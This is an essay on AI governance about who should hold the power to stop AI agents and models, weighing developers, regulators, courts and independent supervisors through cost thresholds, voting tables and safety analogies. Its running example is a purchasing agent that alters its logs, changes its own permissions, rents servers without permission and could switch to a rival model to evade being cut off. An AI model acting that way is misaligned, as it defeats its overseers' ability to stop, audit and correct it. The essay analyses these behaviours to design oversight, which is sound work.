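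Suppose that suspending the purchasing agent for a few days would cost $50,000 in late deliveries, and that leaving a dangerous agent in place would cost $950,000. Suspension makes sense once the probability of danger exceeds 5%. If the firm could block only the agent's orders above $10,000, at a cost of $2,000, a probability of just over 0.2% would be enough. But if the only way to stop the agent were to withdraw its model from every customer, at a cost of $500 million, the probability would have to exceed 99.8%. A strange invoice might therefore be enough reason to block large orders, but hardly enough to withdraw the model.

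The person who decides may not bear all of these costs, and that changes when they act.

| Who decides | Their share of the cost of a needless stop | Their share of the loss from no stop | They stop once the danger exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who bears everything | $50,000 | $950,000 | 5% |
| Someone who bears a tenth of the loss | $50,000 | $95,000 | 34% |
| Someone who bears a tenth of the cost | $5,000 | $950,000 | 0.5% |

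A software firm that would lose its fees during a suspension, but pay for only a tenth of the damage to others, would wait too long to stop an AI agent. Suppose the evidence grew stronger each day, raising the probability of danger from 6% to 12%, then 24%, then 48%. Someone who bore all the damage would stop the agent on the first day, while the firm would stop it on the fourth. Making the firm liable for more of the damage would lead it to act sooner. An official whom voters would blame for a disaster but not for lost business may stop systems too readily.

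People also wait for reasons other than money. Pilots are supposed to abandon a landing if their approach is unstable, but Perez cites research showing that they do so only about 3% of the time, even though they would be in the crash themselves. Most of those landings presumably end safely, so pilots may learn that carrying on works. Staff could easily learn the same lesson from a hundred harmless alerts.

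### The developer

Developers can act quickly and usually know the most about their systems. In TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World's Most Powerful*, Ranjith Raghunath of CX Data Labs gives another reason to leave the decision with them. He argues that a government would need some way to watch everybody's use of AI in order to police criminals' use of it from outside. He therefore thinks companies are the best place to regulate AI, despite the flaws.

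The main objection is that a developer bears only part of the loss. It may also be unable to stop an agent. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, explains in *AI 'kill switch' could shut internet* that the program that runs an agent can be as short as 20 to 30 lines of code. If one company's model stops responding, the program can send its requests to another company's model, including one in China. If the developer of the purchasing agent's model cut off access, the agent might keep buying parts by using a competitor's model.

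Nguyen concludes that the only guaranteed kill switch would shut down the whole internet. This may be true for an agent that has copied itself to many computers, but most agents are easier to stop. The manufacturer can cancel the purchasing agent's passwords and block its payments, and a replacement model would not restore them. Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND says in the same article that stopping a system in a single building or data centre could be "trivially easy".

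A developer should be able to stop its own model immediately, and the deployer should be able to stop the agent, but neither can stop a careless competitor.

### A government agency

*An AI 'Kill Switch'*, an article by the campaign group ControlAI, describes a developer that notices a serious problem in another company's system. The developer might need hours or days to reach the right people there and persuade them to act. A regulator might also have to stop several companies' systems at once, which no developer could do. An agency with the legal power, the technical staff and a current list of emergency contacts could stop one company's system quickly or several companies' systems at once.

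Aviation has the best working example. After the second of two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which together killed 346 people, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the model on 13 March 2019. It did not need a judge's permission and did not wait for investigators to establish the cause. The order took effect immediately and barred American airlines from flying the plane anywhere and everyone else from flying it in American airspace. Planes already in the air could continue to their "soonest planned landing".

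The case also shows how an agency can act late. China grounded the plane on 11 March and the European regulator did so on 12 March, which left the FAA as the last of the world's main aviation regulators to act. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that the FAA had let Boeing check its own aircraft. An AI regulator that relied on developers for its information would probably also act late, and an AI system's logs leave more room for disagreement than a crash does.

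A government may also have its own reasons to keep a system running. Reason notes that the federal government has been taking ownership stakes in technology companies, so an official who ordered a stop might reduce the value of a public investment. The armed forces may depend on the same system. It also isn't clear which American official would take the lead. Perez counts five officials with security tasks under the executive order of June 2026, in departments including Homeland Security and the Treasury, and none is in charge of the others.

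The Office of Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026) supports a federal power to stop AI systems by noting that OpenAI's agents operated unchecked on the internet for four days. That was far too long, but officials could not have shortened it much without knowing whose agents they were. An agency therefore needs a way to trace agents as well as the power to stop them.

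### A judge

Under American workplace-safety law, an inspector who finds an imminent danger in a factory can warn the employer and the workers but cannot close the factory. The inspector must recommend action to the Secretary of Labor, who must then ask a federal district court for an order.

Having a court decide whether to stop an AI system has advantages. A judge has no shares in the developer and no political campaign to run. Both sides can present evidence, and the public can usually read the reasons for the decision. But preparing a petition takes time, and if the danger is real, the harm grows with every hour of delay. Few judges will have seen an agent's logs before.

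Other safety laws reduce the delay in different ways, as Perez describes. Under the Clean Air Act, the US environmental regulator normally has to sue, but when a lawsuit is impracticable it can issue its own order for up to sixty days. The EU's Seveso Directive on major industrial accidents goes further by requiring national authorities to prohibit the use of a plant whose safety measures are seriously deficient.

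The Clean Air Act looks like the best model for an AI emergency, although sixty days would be a very long time to suspend a model with millions of users. An agency could act alone for a few days but would then have to persuade a judge to extend the suspension. Mike Litvinenko, chief executive of Eximion, proposes much the same division in TechRound. Under his proposal, developers would keep their own emergency stops, and a public body with technical expertise would hold the formal power, subject to a clear standard of evidence and court oversight.

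Another useful rule in American workplace law is that a judge's order halting dangerous work cannot exclude the people needed to shut the operation down safely. The June 2026 order to Anthropic did almost the reverse by initially barring the company's foreign staff from the models they might have had to repair.

### An outside supervisor

Rosenbacke and colleagues want a supervisor inside each frontier laboratory who can say no. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators the same access as employees. The proposal adds independent funding and a power to stop three kinds of action:

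- starting a training run above a stated amount of computing
- releasing a model above a stated level of capability
- letting autonomous agents operate outside a sealed test environment

The participating laboratories would pay into a common fund, so none would pay its own supervisor. A concern would go first to a named senior person at the laboratory, then to the board, then to an independent body, with a time limit at each stage. The person with the power to stop the system would not report to the chief executive, who therefore could not dismiss them. A contract could set this up before any legislature acts, but according to the proposal, the arrangement would eventually need a law to last.

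The idea comes from banking. A bank supervisor starts by asking a question, then sends a warning, then gives an order, and as a last resort can withdraw the bank's licence. Supervisors use the milder measures far more often than they withdraw licences, but a warning works only if the bank believes that an order may follow.

The main objection, which also comes from banking, is that a supervisor may be reluctant to use its strongest power. FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, had worried about Credit Suisse for years and had used many of its powers, but never the strongest, before the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. An AI supervisor who has worked in a laboratory's building for two years may be just as reluctant to halt a $1 billion training run. The laboratories could also write the contract so that the power almost never applies. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest asking who can fire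 the supervisor and who pays the supervisor's pension. This is a good test of independence, but even an independent supervisor may lack the courage to act. And when a developer publishes a model's weights, there is no single company in which to place a supervisor.

A supervisor's agreement should be necessary to start something risky, but not to stop it. Suppose the developer and the supervisor judge independently, and each stops 2% of harmless systems and misses 10% of dangerous ones. If both must agree to a stop, they miss 19% of dangerous systems. If either can stop a system alone, they miss only 1%, but they stop about 4% of harmless ones. The proposal by Rosenbacke and colleagues follows this principle, because the supervisor can block a launch without the developer's consent.

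Rafael Sarim Oezdemir of EZContacts tells TechRound that an independent international authority, rather than national supervisors, should have the power to stop AI systems, because governments, like developers, have too many interests of their own. This would solve the problem of governments protecting their own industries, but they would have to create the authority and then obey it. According to Demetrius Floudas, an AI lawyer at Cambridge, the Digital Cooperation Organisation, an intergovernmental body, agreed in February 2026 to begin work on a binding treaty on AI risk, but this is still a long way from having inspectors.

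### Several holders

Giving more people the power to stop a system makes it less likely that all of them will overlook a danger, but more likely that one of them will stop something harmless. The table is for five holders who have the same error rates as before and are assumed to judge independently.

| Rule | Harmless systems stopped | Dangerous systems missed |
|---|---|---|
| One holder decides | 2% | 10% |
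| Any one of five may stop | 9.6% | 0.001% |
| Any two of five may stop | 0.4% | 0.05% |
| All five must agree | Almost none | 41% |

If any one of the five can stop the system, a harmless system keeps running only if all five judge it correctly, which happens with probability 0.98⁵, or 90.4%. If all five must agree to stop it, a dangerous system is stopped only if all five recognise the danger, which happens with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%.

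Most alerts are probably false alarms, so even a 9.6% chance of stopping a harmless system would lead to many mistaken stops. If 10 out of 1,000 alerts are real, letting any one of five parties stop a system would halt about 95 harmless systems. Requiring two of the five to agree would halt about four harmless systems and still catch nearly every dangerous one. Requiring all five to agree would miss about four of the ten dangerous systems.

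These results depend on independent judgement, which is hard to get. If all five holders read the same report from the developer and draw the same conclusion, they are in effect one holder, and every rule in the table gives 2% and 10%. Partial dependence is also a serious problem. If the agent has altered its log well enough to fool everyone in 5% of dangerous cases, no voting rule can miss fewer than 5% of those cases, even with fifty holders. Giving one holder the bank's payment records and another the victim's server logs would be more useful than adding three people who all read the developer's report.

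Dividing a power can also make people less willing to use it. Any of the riders who passed the man on the escalator near Boston could have stopped it, but each may have expected somebody else to. Getting a second vote also takes time. One person should therefore be able to order a narrow, reversible stop alone, while a second vote makes more sense for a stop that would affect many people.

Perez wants several holders for a different reason. No one company controls every part of an agent, so he proposes requiring each company to maintain a working way to stop its own part and to use it when ordered. All the companies whose cooperation is needed to stop an agent would have to agree on a binding plan before anyone deployed it. In an emergency, the responsible agency could give orders to cloud providers, hosting services and the operators of the gateways that carry an agent's requests to its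 tools. Officials lack these emergency powers today.

Coordination is the weak point of this plan. A stop that only three of five companies carry out may leave a payment half made or the agent running on somebody else's machine. Perez acknowledges that even a single authority would have to keep in touch with every company, put the steps in the right order and check that each had worked. Dividing that job among several agencies would make it harder. The plan agreed before deployment should therefore name one organisation to coordinate the stop, even if it can't carry out every step.

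### Letting many warn and few decide

California's refinery rule lets any employee recommend a shutdown but leaves the order to the operator in charge. This makes sense because cutting the power at the wrong moment can cause the release everybody is trying to prevent.

An administrator who shuts down the wrong server might disable the monitoring that was keeping an agent in check. Shutting down an engine had a similar effect in July 2013, after a locomotive caught fire on a train parked for the night above the Quebec town of Lac-Mégantic. Firefighters shut the engine down, as the railway's instructions directed. But the engine had been supplying the air brakes, and the driver had set too few hand brakes to hold the train without them. The train later rolled downhill, derailed in the centre of the town and exploded, killing 47 people.

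Letting only experts decide is also risky because they may misread a warning. At a DuPont chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, operators attributed several high-pressure alarms to a familiar drainage problem. A toxic gas killed four workers. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) cites the emergency systems in refineries and chemical plants that halt a process when hazardous conditions appear. These systems don't depend on an operator's interpretation, but engineers have to specify the dangerous pressure or temperature in advance, and few kinds of power-seeking are as easy to measure.

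People who can report an AI system but can't stop it also need a response to their reports. On modern British trains, the passenger alarm applies the brakes if the train is at a platform, but between stations it alerts the driver, who decides where to stop. When smoke filled a London Underground carriage at Holland Park in 2013, passengers pulled the alarm, saw no response and could not open the doors. About thirteen of them, including some children, climbed out onto the track. Similarly, an accounts clerk who reports an AI agent and hears nothing might try to shut it down herself.

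For the purchasing agent, the power to stop could be divided like this, with wider stops requiring better evidence:

| Stop | Who could order it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Block large orders | Any manager at the manufacturer | An unexplained change of permissions |
| Suspend the agent | Finance director or head of IT | An altered log or an unapproved contract |
| Close its rented servers | Manufacturer or cloud provider; an agency in an emergency | Signs that the agent is running there without permission |
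| Close the software firm's account with the developer | Developer | Signs that the firm's other agents are doing the same |
| Withdraw the model from everyone | Developer; an agency for a few days, then only with a judge's approval | A serious danger that narrower stops would not end |

The clerk and the supplier could warn any of these people, and the person who received a warning would have to reply.

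### No dedicated government power

Some critics would not give officials any shutdown power. Developers already stop their own systems, Hugging Face locked the agents out without official help, and people harmed by an agent can sue. Adam Thierer told Reason that a federal power is "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to end an emergency. Officials would always have the power but would rarely know enough to use it quickly. The 2010 plan for an internet kill switch failed partly because people feared that central control would create a single point of failure.

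A second argument is that a national switch would not make a country much safer. Hale's *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (2026) reports that the British government rejected calls for one in September, on the grounds that superintelligent systems built in the United States would still overpower Britain. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch, and why is it hard to build* (2026) says, without giving a count, that most experts consider AI kill switches impractical because the systems run in many data centres with robust backups.

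The fear of abuse is a strong reason to keep a government's power to stop AI systems narrow. The argument about foreign systems is weaker, because a government that can't stop an agent in Texas may still be able to stop one in Manchester. The difficulty of stopping a system spread over many data centres is mainly a reason not to rely on a single switch.

Even without a law written for the purpose, officials could probably still stop AI systems. The June 2026 order took two models offline under an export law. Opponents of a dedicated power would therefore have to limit the export-control power as well. Otherwise, officials could still shut down models without the triggers, deadlines and appeals that a new law could include.

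### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon's 2026 measures against Anthropic show how officials might misuse the power to stop an AI system. The department designated the company a supply-chain risk under a statute that, according to TechRound, the government had historically reserved for foreign adversaries such as the Chinese firm Huawei. Andrellos Mitchell, a lawyer, told TechRound that the department did so after Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons. In a preliminary ruling, a federal judge found that the blacklisting was probably unlawful retaliation under the First Amendment, which protects free speech.

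Those measures drove customers away from Anthropic but did not shut down any of its models. The Commerce Department shut one down a few months later, in June. No public evidence shows that the June order was also retaliation, and officials cited a separate reason, the method for getting past the model's filters. But they kept their evidence secret, so outsiders could not rule out retaliation. If the government had published even a short statement of its findings, Anthropic could have answered it and a judge could have tested it.

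The power to stop an AI system can influence its developer even when nobody uses it. A developer that fears a shutdown may accept military contracts it would otherwise refuse, or make its chatbot speak more favorably of the president. A power created specifically to stop AI systems could make threats of a shutdown more effective, so the conditions for using it should depend only on what the AI system did, not on the developer's attitude.

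Private holders of a stop switch can also misuse it. A developer might cut off a competitor's agents and call it a safety measure, and a cloud provider might do the same to a customer during a fee dispute. A rival supplier could send false warnings about the purchasing agent. Ryoji Morii of the company Insynergy writes in TechRound that concentrated authority invites abuse, but authority spread too widely is useless when people need it.

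Railways tolerate some misuse of passenger alarms because each false alarm does limited harm. Perez cites a British train operator that recorded 219 malicious uses in 2018, which caused just over 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes per use. The law punishes people who pull the alarm without reasonable cause but leaves it within everyone's reach. A similar rule would suit small stops to AI systems. It would penalize people who invented evidence but not those who acted honestly on weak evidence.

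### Limits on an order

Perez proposes that an emergency order identify the activity that has to stop, disturb other users as little as possible, and give reasons. The order would expire after a short time unless officials showed again that it was necessary. It would also state the conditions for restarting the activity and name who can certify that they have been met. Anyone affected would be able to get a prompt review.

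Requiring officials to give reasons would have helped most in the Anthropic cases. Officials may have to keep some details secret, since explaining how to get past a filter would help attackers. They could still publish what kind of danger they found and show the rest to a judge. Customers as well as the developer should be able to seek review, because customers may lose more. A hospital that has lost its scheduling system can't wait two months for a hearing.

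A time limit forces officials to look at the evidence again, but they might renew an order out of habit. Each renewal should require new evidence, such as a test showing that the problem remains. A judge should also be able to block a new order that does the same thing as the old one under another name. The Interior Department issued such an order in 2010 to get around the ruling against its drilling moratorium.

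Legislators can also act before an emergency to make mistakes less harmful. Perez suggests holding certain transfers, deletions and messages for a while before they become final. With a one-day hold on unusually large payments at its bank, the manufacturer would lose less if it suspended the agent a few hours late. He would also require hospitals, banks and utilities to keep a minimum service going without AI. The delay reduces L in the formula and gives people more time to find out whether they need to stop the system. The backup reduces S, which makes an early stop easier to justify.

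### Starting again

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX for twenty months. Before letting it fly again, the agency required a software change and new training, but it did not require the accident investigations to be finished. It had used a similar approach in 2013, when it grounded the Boeing 787 after two battery failures and required airlines to modify the battery system by an approved method.

The manufacturer could treat its purchasing agent the same way. Before restarting the agent, the manufacturer would restore the $10,000 limit somewhere the agent can't reach, cancel the rented servers, move the logs to a separate system and test whether the agent tries the same thing again. The software firm could do much of this work, but someone else should certify it, because the firm earns nothing while the agent is idle. A second signature is most useful here, since a day's delay in restarting usually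 does much less harm than restarting an agent that nobody has fixed.

The comparison with aircraft has limits. The FAA knew how many planes there were, and a fault repaired in a plane stays repaired, while a model's conduct may return in a different form after retraining. It would be sensible to restart a model in stages, first with a few users and restricted permissions, as Anthropic and the government did in June.

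Restart conditions can also conflict with time limits. If an emergency order expires because an official missed a deadline, a dangerous system could restart without being repaired. Victorian railways faced a similar question and chose caution. Crews put small explosive charges on the rails to warn approaching drivers, and under the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rules, a driver who heard the bang but saw no further signal had to treat its absence as a sign of danger.

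Rosenbacke and colleagues would apply that principle to ordinary agents, each of which would stop on a fixed date unless a named owner renewed it. This works well for a purchasing agent, whose owner can renew it in a minute. The same default would be dangerous for a government order against a model that millions of people use, because officials could keep the model offline by doing nothing. An order on that scale should lapse unless the government proves its case again before the deadline. However, any agent that has already broken its limits should stay off until someone has checked the repair.
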